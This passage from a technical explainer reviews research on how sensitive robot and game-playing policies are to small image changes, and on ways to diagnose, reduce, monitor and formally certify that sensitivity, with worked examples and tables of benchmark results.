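| Camera moved | up to 5° and 1 cm, 10° and 3 cm, 15° and 5 cm | 68.5% | 46.0% | 31.5% |
| Out-of-focus blur | 0.5, 1.7, 4 pixels | 72.5% | 27.0% | 0.0% |
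| Part of the view blocked | 10%, 20%, 40% | 62.0% | 45.0% | 21.5% |
| Irrelevant objects added | 1, 3, 5 | 75.5% | 82.0% | 93.0% |

At least part of the drop in success under mild changes probably comes from some difference between the altered and unaltered runs other than the intended change. JPEG compression at quality 90 is barely visible, yet success fell by more than 20 percentage points, which would suggest extreme brittleness if the compression alone were responsible. But very different mild changes produced almost the same score, and adding five objects did much less harm than adding one. Even a slight error in the robot's joint readings, which doesn't change the image, lowered success to 76%. *LIBERO-MOR* does not explain this pattern. Sending the images through the same software with the strength of the change set to zero would help show whether success drops even when the images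 are not altered.

Comparing strengths within a row avoids most of this problem. Making the brightness change stronger hardly affected π0.5's success rate, but moving the camera further cut it by more than half. The policies also differ greatly. UniVLA's success rate fell from 79% to 4% under the mildest motion blur, while TBD-VLA's stayed at about 65% at all three strengths.

Xiao and colleagues found a similar contrast between light and geometry in simulated tasks with two policies, π0.5 and DeepThinkVLA. They scored each policy by the percentage of its normal performance that remained after a change. The average score stayed between 91.7% and 102.7% as they varied the colour of the light, but fell to 64.2% as they shifted the image further. Rotating the image by 30 degrees left DeepThinkVLA's score 40.6 percentage points above that of π0.5. Noise in the robot's movements did more damage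 than any of these changes, lowering scores to as little as 30.4%.

### Combined changes

Several things often change at once in a real kitchen or workshop. If one change leaves 80% of a policy's normal success rate and another leaves 70%, the two together would leave 56%, provided their effects were independent. *LIBERO-Plus* tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes and found that success was consistently lower than this calculation would predict.

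Xiao and colleagues report much larger losses. They tested 12 VLA models under three combinations of changes, and the models kept an average of 9.3% of their normal performance.

| Combination | Average performance kept |
|---|---|
| Noisy movements and a different starting state of the robot | 16.5% |
| Noisy movements, a resized target, a shifted image and a moved camera | 8.5% |
| Eight changes, including noisy movements, a resized target, background and lighting | 2.9% |

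These results provide little evidence about visual sensitivity, because all three combinations include noise in the robot's movements, and the first doesn't directly alter the camera image at all. The researchers also chose combinations and strengths that severely impaired their two test policies, so the averages describe difficult cases rather than ordinary use. Finally, the models' average success rate was only 22.3% before any change, since the tasks were new to them. Keeping 9.3% of that leaves a success rate of around 2%, which makes it hard to tell one model from another.

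### A simulated benchmark checked on a real robot

In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested two policies, ACT and π0.5, on 28 simulated tasks, 16 with one arm and 12 with two. They trained both on 100 demonstrations per task, without any changes. ACT is fairly small and learned only from these demonstrations, while π0.5 had also trained on large amounts of web data. The researchers then applied 19 changes to the images, instructions or objects, with 200 runs for each task and change.

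| | ACT, one arm | ACT, two arms | π0.5, one arm | π0.5, two arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success without changes | 29.2% | 44.5% | 21.2% | 12.6% |
| Average loss from visual changes | 28.6 | 29.1 | 7.7 | 9.9 |

The losses appear to be in percentage points, averaged over tasks that the policy completed at least 10% of the time without changes. Morgan and colleagues suggest that web training made π0.5 less sensitive to visual changes. This is plausible, but π0.5 also started with a lower success rate. A policy that succeeds in 20% of runs can't lose 29 points, so it would be fairer to compare the fraction of its original success rate that each policy keeps.

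They also tested ACT on a real arm, with five tasks, seven conditions and 20 runs of each combination. The simulated success rates explained about half of the variation in the real ones (R² = 0.49). Chance accounts for some of the mismatch, since a success rate from 20 runs has a standard error of up to 11 points. The simulated and real results differed by 12.3 points on average when measured relative to each policy's success without changes. The simulation seems good enough to identify large losses but not to predict how often a particular robot will fail. The hardware test also left out camera movement, which greatly reduces success rates in other benchmarks.

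### Which changes count as near-identical

These benchmarks combine changes that a person would barely notice with changes to the task itself.

| Type of change | Examples | Is the correct action the same? | Near-identical pair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely visible | JPEG quality 90, blur of half a pixel | Yes | Yes |
| Visible but irrelevant | New wall texture, dimmer light, camera turned by 2° | Usually | Yes, if defined by the task rather than by appearance |
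| New viewpoint | Camera moved 75° around the scene | Usually | No |
| Missing information | 40% of the view blocked, heavy blur | Yes, but the image may not show it | No |
| Different task | Target moved or resized, arm starting in another pose | Often not | No |

Only the first two types directly test for inconsistent actions. Failures after a large viewpoint change still matter, but they show that the policy can't adapt to a new view, not that it reacts to trivial differences.

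Even when an image change is barely visible, the drop in success rate depends on both the policy's visual sensitivity and how much error the task tolerates. An extra error of 5 mm may prevent a robot from inserting a plug but not from picking up a cube, so the same policy can seem brittle on one task and robust on another.

A simulator allows a more direct test. The tester saves a state from a successful run, then restarts from it several times with the same random noise. One run uses only original images. The others use altered images for a set number of frames, then switch back to the originals. Suppose success is 95% with no altered frames, 94% with ten and 50% with a hundred. The policy can then correct a brief error but not a lasting one, so a flickering lamp would matter much less than a dirty lens. Repeating the runs with original images shows how often the outcome changes by chance.

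## Finding the cause and reducing the sensitivity

A tester who has confirmed an inconsistent action knows which image change triggered it, but not why the policy reacted to that change. The reason affects the repair, because a policy that depends on a shadow needs different training from one that loses track of a cup among other objects.

### Cues that predict the expert's action

A policy trained by imitation tends to rely on anything in the image that predicts the expert's action, whether or not the expert acted on it. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, call this error causal confusion. In their example, a network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. The driver brakes for pedestrians, but the light also predicts braking well, because a driver who was braking a moment ago is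 usually still braking.

Suppose a recording has 3,000 frames and ten stops, each with 30 frames of braking, and a dashboard brake light follows the pedal by one frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only on the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it, so it is right 99.3% of the time. But a car following this rule on the road would never start to brake, because the light stays off until the car brakes. A network that can't see the dashboard would probably drive better, even though it has less information.

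De Haan and colleagues found a similar problem in Atari games when they printed the player's previous action on the screen. They addressed it by training policies that use different combinations of cues, then choosing between them by asking an expert or trying them in the game. More recordings of the same kind would not help a driving policy that relies on the dashboard brake light, because the light comes on at every stop. This fits the PerturBot experiment, in which extra demonstrations reduced reliance on shortcuts much less than altered ones did.

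### Sensitive features that policies share

Some sensitivity has causes beyond a single unlucky training run. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features across MDPs*, Korkmaz (2022) took a single frame from an Atari game and computed a small change that altered the policy's action. She then added the same change to every frame of another episode or of a different game. Random noise of the same size did little harm.

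The table gives the impact on the policy's score, where 0 means no loss and 1 means the lowest possible score. Korkmaz computed the patterns with two methods, one of which concentrates the change in fewer pixels.

| Pattern | BankHeist | RoadRunner | JamesBond | CrazyClimber | TimePilot | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, same game | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| Standard, another game | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
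| Fewer pixels, same game | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Fewer pixels, another game | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Random noise | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The patterns with fewer pixels did damage in all six games, even when they came from another game. The standard patterns from another game did serious damage only in RoadRunner and Pong. The evidence for shared sensitivity is therefore strong in those two games but depends on the method in the other four.

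Korkmaz argues that the games contain features that help a policy choose good actions but can be altered by tiny pixel changes. The policies in the table also share a training algorithm, so the algorithm or the network design could be part of the cause. A useful test is to add the same pattern to the input images of several separately trained policies. If the pattern changes every policy's actions, retraining from different random weights probably won't fix the problem.

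### Attention and heat maps

Many vision networks divide an image into patches and combine information from them using weights, known as attention. A heat map of these weights may show that much of a policy's attention falls on a bright toy beside the cup. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Attentive Feature Aggregation*, studied whether such maps predict failure. They tested policies in simulated scenes with new lighting or tabletop textures, and measured the share of attention that fell on the robot and the objects it handled. This share had a correlation of 0.81 with success in the altered scenes. Success was also higher when attention was concentrated in a few places.

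The correlation makes misplaced attention a plausible cause but doesn't confirm it. The networks were also trained differently, which could affect both attention and success.

A heat map also doesn't show what later layers do with the information. Suppose the cup's patches receive 90% of the attention and the toy's receive 10%, but later layers multiply the cup's signal by 0.1 and the toy's by 2. The contributions to the action are then 0.09 and 0.2, so the toy has more than twice the effect of the cup despite getting a ninth of the attention. Earlier layers also mix information between patches, so a patch over the cup may carry information about the toy.

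### Covering or replacing one region

A better test changes the suspected region of the image and measures the action again. To check whether a driving policy relies on the brake light, the tester covers the light in frames where the driver is braking for a pedestrian. If the policy stops braking, it depends on the light. The tester then pastes a lit brake light into frames of an empty road. If the policy brakes, the light alone is enough to trigger braking.

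The same idea can explain a changed action between an original image x and an altered image x′. The tester copies one region of x back into x′ to make a third image, x″, and calculates how much of the change disappears:

share removed = 1 − ‖π(x″) − π(x)‖ / ‖π(x′) − π(x)‖

Suppose dimming a lamp moves the robot's planned reach by 4 cm. If restoring only the area around the gripper's shadow brings the reach to within 1 cm of the original, that area accounts for 75% of the change. The policy must use the same random noise for the original, dimmed and partly restored images, and if it receives several frames, the tester has to edit every frame.

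The shares for different regions need not add up to 100%. If the brake light also reflects in the windscreen, either cue may be enough to produce the same action, in which case covering just one would change nothing. The tester should therefore also try covering suspected regions in pairs.

If the replacement is a black rectangle, the policy may react to the unusual rectangle rather than to the loss of what it covers. Chakraborty and Bansal avoided a conspicuous patch by covering the misleading runway marking with the colour of the runway. It also helps to try several replacements and to cover an equal area elsewhere as a control. Even a clear change in action isn't always a fault, since covering a cup should change the action of a robot reaching for it.

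### More varied training data

Once the tester knows which cue misleads the policy, the simplest repair is to make that cue useless in training. Data augmentation does this by altering the recorded images while keeping the expert's actions. If the training images show the brake light on or off at random, the light no longer predicts braking, and the network has to use other cues. In a simulator, developers can use domain randomisation, which gives every training run different textures, lamps and camera positions.

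Training on a kind of change can bring large gains for that kind of change, as it did for OpenVLA-OFT with moved cameras and for the two policies that CFNBC repaired. It is less clear how much such training helps with other changes.

Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *STRONG-VLA*, fine-tuned three VLA models in two stages. In the first stage, they altered the instructions and then the images, with increasing severity. In the second, they used only unaltered demonstrations, to restore precision. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, averaged over the kinds of image change in each group.

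| Model | Unaltered tasks | 12 kinds of change used in training | 4 kinds kept for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | −1.0 | +4.2 | +0.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | −0.8 | +2.2 | −0.6 |
| π0 | +2.8 | +6.3 | +0.6 |

About half of π0's gain was on shifted images, where success rose from 52.5% to 88.75%. Success on unaltered tasks fell slightly in simulation. On a real robot, the fine-tuned model succeeded in 6 of 10 unaltered runs of one task, compared with 8 for the original, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

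The four new visual changes in the last column, all types of noise that varied over time, lowered the original models' success by less than two points on average, so there was little to gain overall. The column is therefore weak evidence that robustness transfers poorly to new visual changes, though Xie and colleagues take it as a sign of this. The main exception was salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white and cut the original OpenVLA's success from 70% to 56%. Fine-tuning raised this to 62%, but success under another type of noise fell by about as much. A comparison with other methods under different settings is more informative. With Gaussian noise, OpenVLA succeeded in 0.8% of runs before fine-tuning and 1.0% after it, while RobustVLA, a method that trains with stronger noise, reached 60.9%. With altered colours, *STRONG-VLA* did better, at 69.3% compared with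 38.1% for RobustVLA. Each method seems to protect mainly against the kinds and strengths of change that it emphasises in training.

The value of the second stage is also uncertain for images. OpenVLA scored 51.1% under the trained image changes when altered and unaltered data were mixed in a single stage, almost the same as the 51.3% from two stages. Separating the data helped more with altered instructions. Xie and colleagues found that the training updates for altered and unaltered data had a cosine similarity of 0.51 for images but only 0.09 for instructions, so there was less conflict to resolve for images.

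### Penalising changes of action

Training can also penalise the policy directly if its action changes between near-identical images. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, describe the problem as a state-adversarial decision process. An adversary can't change the true state s, but it can replace what the policy observes with any ŝ from a set B(s), such as all images within one grey level of the original. The policy chooses its action based on ŝ, but the reward and next state depend on that action and s.

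For a DQN, the penalty on each training frame is

max( max_(ŝ∈B(s)) [ max_(a≠a*) Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) ], −c )

where a* is the best-scoring action on the original frame and c is a small positive number. The calculation looks for the altered frame on which another action does best compared with a*. If the other action leads by 0.12 on that frame, the penalty is 0.12. Training then lowers the penalty until a* leads by at least c even in the worst case. For continuous actions, the penalty is based on the largest distance between π(s) and π(ŝ).

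The table gives scores on unaltered frames, followed by scores under a computed change of at most one grey level.

| Training | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21 → −21 | 34 → 0 | 1,308 → 56 |
| With attacked frames | 10 → −21 | 25 → 0 | 1,126 → 9 |
| With the penalty | 21 → 21 | 30 → 30 | 1,235 → 1,232 |

The penalty gave almost complete protection but lowered the normal score by 12% in Freeway and 6% in BankHeist. Simply attacking half the frames during training lowered the normal scores without protecting the policy. The penalty protects only against small pixel changes, though, since the SA-DQN policy described earlier collapsed in Pong once pixels changed by three grey levels.

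Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much reward the adversary can take away. Let V(s) be the total reward the policy can expect from state s, and Ṽ(s) the total under the strongest adversary. Then

max_s [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ α max_s max_(ŝ∈B(s)) D_TV(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

α = 2 (1 + γ / (1 − γ)²) R_max

D_TV is the total variation distance, or how much probability the policy moves from some actions to others. R_max is the largest possible reward in one step, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less.

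The bound is very loose. If γ is 0.99 and each reward is between 0 and 1, α is about 19,800, but the policy can't lose more than 100 in total. The bound is therefore useful only if no allowed image change shifts more than about 0.5% of the probability between actions. A DQN always takes its top action, so D_TV is either 0 or 1, and the bound is useless if an allowed change can alter the action on even one frame. The theorem is a good reason to penalise changes of action, but it doesn't give a practical estimate of the damage.

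A stable action is not necessarily a good one. In an example with three states, the best policy earns a reward of 100 normally and 0 if an adversary can disguise any state as any other. A policy that tosses a coin earns 50 in both cases because it ignores what it observes.

The penalty can also conflict with the task if B(s) is too large. Suppose a faint road marking is 10 grey levels brighter than the road and can be in two places, each requiring a different action. With a limit of 5 grey levels, an image with a marking in both places, each 5 levels brighter than the road, belongs to the allowed sets of both originals. The penalty then pushes the policy towards the same action for both. A pixel limit should therefore stay below half the contrast of the faintest object that matters to the task.

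### Pooling that selects task regions

A policy built on a pre-trained vision network often receives a single summary of the whole image, which includes the table's texture and any irrelevant objects. Tsagkas and colleagues left the vision network unchanged and added a small layer that learns which patches to include. For patch i, it calculates

w_i = exp(q · k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q · k_j / √d)

and passes Σ_i w_i v_i to the policy. The lists k_i and v_i come from the patch's features, d is the length of k_i, and q is a learned list that stays the same for every image. Training adjusts q, so that patches that help predict the expert's action receive more weight.

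Suppose a cup covers 4 of 196 patches, and the score q · k_i / √d is 6 for those patches and 0 for the rest. The cup then receives 89% of the weight, compared with 2% in a plain average. If a new object covers 20 background patches and they also score 0, the object receives 1% of the weight, compared with 10% in a plain average. But if the object looks like the cup and its patches score 6, it receives 82%. The method should therefore work best when distractors don't look like the target.

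With the added layer, average success in the unaltered simulated scenes rose from 63.1% to 66.4%. In altered scenes, success tripled for several vision networks, though two networks trained mainly to describe whole images did not benefit. On a real arm that put a small box into a tin, the score without distractors fell from 87.5% to 85.0%. With up to seven unfamiliar objects on the table, it rose from 17.5% to 75.0%. Each score comes from 20 runs, with half credit for picking up the box. None of the 60 demonstrations included distractors, so the layer did not need examples of them.

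An attention layer would not cure causal confusion, because it learns its weights from the same demonstrations. It would also attend to a brake light that predicts the expert's action.

### Adapting during a run

Developers can't anticipate every visual fault, so another approach is to adjust the policy while the robot is working. *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2026) does this using the actions in a predicted chunk that the robot has not executed. In the paper's simulated tests, SmolVLA, a small VLA model, predicts 50 actions at a time, and the robot executes 8 before the model predicts again. The 42 leftover actions cover the same period as the first 42 of the next chunk.

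If the camera image blurs between the two predictions, the leftover actions come from a clear image and the new ones from a blurred image. The method, called SALT, briefly trains part of the model to reproduce the leftover actions from the blurred image. The model then generates its chunk of actions again, and SALT repeats the process for later chunks. Timing is essential, because shifting the leftover actions by only four steps removed the whole benefit.

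Lee and colleagues tested SALT on ten long simulated tasks with four types of blur and with fog. When the disturbance began partway through a task, SALT raised the success rate from 43.9% to 53.2% for SmolVLA and from 58.7% to 66.0% for GR00T N1.7. On a real robot, it raised average progress through the task from 0.49 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. For SmolVLA, the benefit depended on when the disturbance began.

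| Disturbance | Without SALT | With SALT |
|---|---|---|
| Present from the start | 32.5% | 32.9% |
| Begins 10% of the way through | 33.5% | 50.0% |
| Begins 75% of the way through | 53.9% | 62.5% |
| Grows gradually from the start | 37.6% | 46.0% |
| Ends after eight predictions | 57.2% | 64.9% |

SALT can't help if the lens was dirty before the run began, because none of the leftover actions would come from a clear image. It may also hold the robot to an outdated plan. If someone knocked the cup while turning off the light, the leftover actions would lead to the cup's old position. The tests didn't cover this case, since they disturbed the view without moving the objects at the same time.

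Adaptation also slows the robot, which had to wait for each updated prediction. On a powerful graphics processor, SmolVLA took 135 milliseconds for a normal prediction and 559 for one with an update. To save time, SALT begins updating only after it detects a sudden change in the visual features. This kept the average computing time at 1.5 times normal in undisturbed runs and 2.9 times normal in disturbed ones. The detector still triggered in 26.5% of undisturbed runs, although the success rate in undisturbed runs fell by only one percentage point. With GR00T N1.7, it never triggered in about a quarter of the disturbed runs.

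### Checking consistency at run time

A monitor can warn when a policy's actions seem inconsistent, without changing the policy. *MARMOT* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) does this for self-driving cars using metamorphic relations. The monitor makes an altered copy of each camera image and runs the driving network on both. A slightly darker copy should produce nearly the same steering angle, and a mirrored copy should produce the opposite angle. The difference between the expected and actual angles is the uncertainty score u_t. The car follows only the action for the original image, so the main overhead is one extra run of the network per image.

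To avoid alarms over single frames, the monitor combines the last k scores:

combined score at time t = Σ_(i=1..k) u_(t−i) / i

With k = 3, a single error of 10 degrees gives combined scores of 10, 5 and 3.3 on successive frames. If the error persists, the scores are 10, 15 and 18.3. The single error would never reach an alarm threshold of 16, but the persistent error would reach it only on the third bad frame, so raising the threshold to reduce false alarms also delays the warning.

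In a small physical car, the monitor's most successful relations detected up to 65% of external problems, such as fog, and all the faulty networks. In simulation, the figures were 54% and 88%. Like other metamorphic tests, the monitor misses cases where the network makes the same mistake on both images.

A different check compares successive frames with the robot's joint readings. If the arm is moving but the image stays the same, the camera feed has probably frozen. *ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the joint positions and recent actions to predict where the gripper should appear and how it should move. If the image doesn't match these predictions, the system may repair the image, slow the robot, execute fewer actions from each chunk, or stop. The table gives success rates for π0 on 40 simulated tasks with this system and with simpler safeguards.

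| Safeguard | Undisturbed | Images arrive late | Pattern over part of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 76.2% | 49.3% |
| Smooth and limit the actions | 82.2% | 70.2% | 30.9% |
| Execute fewer actions per chunk | 91.7% | 70.7% | 32.4% |
| Stop when images seem old | 93.1% | 0.0% | 48.5% |
| ActFovea | 93.8% | 86.0% | 90.3% |

Smoothing directly reduces sudden changes of action, but a robot sometimes needs to move suddenly. Even without a disturbance, smoothing lowered the robot's performance by almost 11 percentage points.

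ActFovea would probably do worse on other visual faults than the 90.3% in the last column suggests. Its repair step assumes that the image is clear at the start and that a fixed pattern is then blended into part of the view, and the test met both assumptions. Without the set of alternative images that includes this repair, success was 16.0%, below the unprotected policy's 49.3%. The system's response to a frozen camera is more convincing. It stopped the robot promptly in all 2,000 of those runs, whereas the unprotected policy kept moving and completed only 3% of the tasks.

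### Sensitivity that moves elsewhere

A repair can make a policy less sensitive to one kind of image change but leave or create a weakness to another. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) computed the smallest image changes that altered the actions of ordinary and adversarially trained Atari policies, then separated those changes into spatial frequencies. High frequencies are fine details that vary from pixel to pixel, and low frequencies are gradual variations across a large area. The changes for the adversarially trained policies contained more low frequencies than those for the ordinary policies.

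The frequency result matters because shadows and uneven lighting also change an image gradually. It may help explain why some of Korkmaz's later tests found policies that were safer against fine computed patterns but more sensitive to everyday lighting. The result alone doesn't prove this explanation, since a shadow differs from the smallest pattern that changes an action.

### Testing the repaired policy

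The tester should check the repaired policy on new pairs, made from frames not used in the diagnosis or the training. The original pairs can still show whether the known fault has gone, but a policy can learn those particular images. The tester should also repeat the closed-loop runs in the familiar setting, with the new computing time included, to measure any loss of normal performance and any delay.

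If a worst-case search found the original fault, the tester has to search again on the repaired policy, because a new pattern may cause a fault even if the old one no longer does. The second search should be at least as thorough as the first, since a weaker one can make the policy look more robust than it is.

At least one kind of image change should be left out of the repair and used only for testing. It must be strong enough to affect the original policy, because otherwise the test can't show an improvement. If the repair used small pixel changes, the test should also include smooth variations in brightness.

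Finally, the tester has to include cases where the action must still change. Suppose the original policy acts inconsistently on 20% of task-preserving pairs and shifts its reach by 8 cm when the cup moves 10 cm. After the repair, it acts inconsistently on 2% of those pairs, but shifts its reach by only 1 cm for the same 10 cm cup movement. The repair has made the policy less sensitive to the tablecloth by making it respond less to the cup's position too, so the tester should reject it.

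## Proving that the action cannot change nearby

A search that finds no changed action doesn't prove that none exists. Suppose each pixel of an 84 by 84 frame may stay the same or move up or down by one grey level. That allows 3^7,056 images, a number with more than 3,300 digits. Nobody can run the policy on all of them, so a proof has to cover the whole set at once.

Mazouni and colleagues write that a verification method either proves that the property holds for every input in the set or returns a counterexample. In practice, there is often a third result, in which the case stays unresolved. Many methods calculate a range that is certain to contain all the policy's possible outputs but may be wider than necessary. If the whole range is acceptable, the proof is complete. If part of it isn't, the policy may have a fault or the range may be too wide.

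A policy that uses two or more discrete actions must switch between them somewhere, so it is impossible to prove for every frame that the action stays the same nearby. The tester can only prove that the action doesn't change within a stated distance of a particular frame. This distance is the frame's certified radius.

### Bounds through the network

One way to get such a proof is to calculate how far each layer's outputs can move, starting from the allowed range of the pixels. Suppose a tiny network receives two pixels, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, and each may change by up to 0.1. The network computes

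a = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and b = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

and the score for "up" exceeds the score for "down" by m = a − 2.5b. On the original image, m is 0.65, so the policy chooses "up".

With the allowed changes, a lies between 0.7 and 1.1, and b lies between 0 and 0.3. Combining the lowest a with the highest b gives a lower bound on m of 0.7 − 2.5 × 0.3 = −0.05, which would mean "down". But these two values can't occur together, because a reaches 0.7 only if x₁ is 0.4, and b reaches 0.3 only if x₁ is 0.6.

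Linear bounds avoid this by keeping track of how each value depends on the pixels. Over the range in question, the straight line 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.075 is never below b. Substituting it for b gives

m ≥ −0.875x₁ + 2.875x₂ − 0.1875

The right-hand side is lowest at x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.3, where it equals 0.15. The score for "up" is therefore higher on every allowed image.

Splitting the set also works here. If the tester handles x₁ below 0.5 and above 0.5 separately, the simple ranges give lower limits of 0.2 and 0.05, both positive. But the computation grows quickly with the number of inputs, since halving the range of every pixel in an 84 by 84 frame would produce 2^7,056 pieces. The bounds also tend to get looser with each layer. Chakraborty and colleagues note that verification methods of this kind often work only for small networks with particular activation functions.

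For a continuous action, the same calculation gives a lowest and a highest command, and the tester checks whether both are within tolerance. Mazouni and colleagues also describe ProVe, a tool that reports the percentage of the input region in which a policy breaks a rule, which is more informative than a yes or no.

Lütjens, Everett and How applied certified bounds to a DQN in 2019. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) point out in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* that this essentially guarantees the stability of the network's own reward estimates, which may differ from the reward the policy actually earns. A related method, CARRL, chooses the action whose score has the highest guaranteed lower limit. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) compared several robust policies in *CROP*, but they could use CARRL only on two tasks with small inputs, of 4 and 25 numbers, and left it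 out of their tests on Atari images.

### The margin calculation

A simpler proof needs only the action margin and a limit on how fast the scores can change, which is a Lipschitz constant for the scores. Suppose the best action leads by 0.8, and no score changes by more than 20 per unit of image distance. If the image moves by a distance d, the best score can fall by at most 20d and any other can rise by at most 20d. The lead therefore shrinks by at most 40d, and the action can't change within

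0.8 / (2 × 20) = 0.02

A Euclidean distance of 0.02 is enough to change one pixel by about five grey levels, but changing every pixel of an 84 by 84 frame by one grey level takes a distance of 0.33.

The hard part is proving a limit as low as 20. The tester can calculate a valid limit by finding the most that each layer could stretch a difference between two inputs and multiplying these factors together. If five layers could each stretch a difference threefold, the limit would be 243 and the radius only 0.0016. The true limit may be much lower, because the difference that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most.

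### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gets a usable limit by changing the policy. The controller adds different random noise to many copies of the frame, runs the network on each, and takes the action with the highest average score. Two nearby frames produce largely overlapping sets of noisy copies, so their average scores can't differ much.

Wu and colleagues prove that the average score changes by at most

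L = √(2/π) × (V_max − V_min) / σ

per unit of Euclidean distance, where V_min and V_max are the lowest and highest possible scores and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If scores lie between −1 and 1 and σ is 0.08, or about 20 grey levels, L is about 20, as in the margin example.

They also prove a more precise radius:

r = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

Here q₁ and q₂ are the average scores of the best two actions, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and Φ⁻¹(q) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction q of the area to its left. If the averages are 0.4 and −0.4, then q₁ is 0.7, q₂ is 0.3 and r is 0.042, about twice the radius from the margin calculation.

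The exact average would need infinitely many copies. Wu and colleagues use 10,000 and allow for a sampling error of

(V_max − V_min) √(ln(1/α) / (2 × 10,000))

in each score, where α is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. With their choice of α = 0.05, the error is 1.2% of the score range. The best action must therefore lead by at least 2.4% of the range to get any certified radius, and the radius in the example falls to 0.039.

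The guarantee applies to the averaged policy, which may act differently from the original. Averaging also takes a lot of computation. SmolVLA, the small VLA model described earlier, takes 135 milliseconds per prediction, so running 10,000 predictions in sequence would take more than 22 minutes for a single chunk of actions.

More noise makes the scores smoother but can shrink the best action's lead, because it hides information the policy needs. In Pong, Wu and colleagues found that a σ between 0.01 and 0.03 suited almost all the policies. At σ = 0.03, with 10,000 copies, the formula can't give a radius above 0.07, even if one action has the highest possible score and all the others have the lowest. In the example frame used earlier, moving the ball ten pixels changes the image by a distance of 2.3.

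In Freeway, policies tolerated much more noise. Three robustly trained policies kept their normal scores even at σ = 4, although black and white pixel values differ by only 1. Their certified radii did not all grow with the noise, and RADIAL's fell slightly. Freeway may be an easy case because the player mostly has to keep moving up the screen, so a policy can score well while making little use of the image.

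### From single frames to whole runs

If every frame of a run has a certified radius larger than the image change, every action stays the same. In a game without randomness, the run and its score also stay the same. But if only 499 of 500 frames have a large enough radius, the action may change on the remaining one. If it does, the policy may receive frames that were not in the original run, and the 499 guarantees don't cover those frames.

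The chances of error also add up over many frames. If each guarantee holds independently with 95% probability, the probability that all of them hold is 60% for ten frames and 0.6% for 100 frames. Lowering α to 0.0001 raises this probability to about 95% for 500 frames, and only increases the lead the best action needs from 2.4% to 4.3% of the score range.

Wu and colleagues use a search that branches at each uncertain frame into every action the allowed image change could cause, then returns the lowest total reward on any branch. With 20 uncertain frames and two possible actions at each, there could be about a million branches. The search works only in games without randomness, and its result applies to one starting state. They limited it to 200 steps in the Atari games, and in Pong it guaranteed a reward above the minimum only for small image changes.

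Kumar and colleagues instead bound the result of the whole run and let individual actions change. Their policy adds noise to each frame once, so it needs no extra runs of the network. Testers play many games to estimate the probability p that this noisy policy wins. If an attacker then alters the frames by ε₁, ε₂ and so on, with √(Σ‖ε_t‖²) ≤ B, the probability of winning is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

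The proof allows the attacker to watch the game and save the largest changes for the most important frames. One of the bounds in *CROP* doesn't cover such an attacker, because it requires the attacker to choose the whole sequence of image changes in advance.

The guarantee gets weaker as the run gets longer. Suppose the noisy policy wins 95% of the time, and each frame may change by 0.1σ.

| Frames in the run | B | Guaranteed chance of winning |
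|---|---|---|
| 100 | σ | 74% |
| 400 | 2σ | 36% |
| 900 | 3σ | 9% |

Kumar and colleagues obtained useful guarantees for a version of Pong that ends after one point, typically about 100 steps. The guaranteed performance was better than an unprotected policy's performance under an actual attack. They report that the guarantees do not scale to the length of a full game. They also prove that the formula can't be improved without further assumptions about the game or the policy, since in the worst case a policy performs exactly as badly as the formula allows. Under attack, their smoothed policies did much better than the guarantee, but the researchers could not tell whether the guarantee was too low or the attack too weak.

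### Replacing the pixel limit with plausible images

A pixel limit includes many images that no camera would produce and leaves out many that a camera would. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) replaces the pixel limit with the set of images that a generator can produce. For the taxiing aircraft described earlier, the generator turns the aircraft's sideways position and heading into a picture of the runway. Two more inputs, called latent variables, account for other differences, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view.

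Connecting the generator to the controller gives one network with four inputs, so the tester can split their ranges finely. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024), Katz and colleagues made this possible by reducing the 200 by 360 colour images to 8 by 16 greyscale ones and training a smaller network to imitate their original generator.

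They then divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they calculated the lowest and highest steering angles over all its states and all allowed latent values, then used these angles to find the cells the aircraft could reach next. A cell is safe if no sequence of these steps starting from it leads off the runway.

The proof covers any starting position on the runway if the heading error is reasonably small. It is inconclusive when the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outwards, with probably too little time to turn. If the aircraft starts out heading within 10 degrees of the centreline's direction, it gets close to the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. This guarantee covers whole runs because the calculation follows the aircraft from step to step. The steering can still differ between two images of the same state, as long as the aircraft stays on the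 runway.

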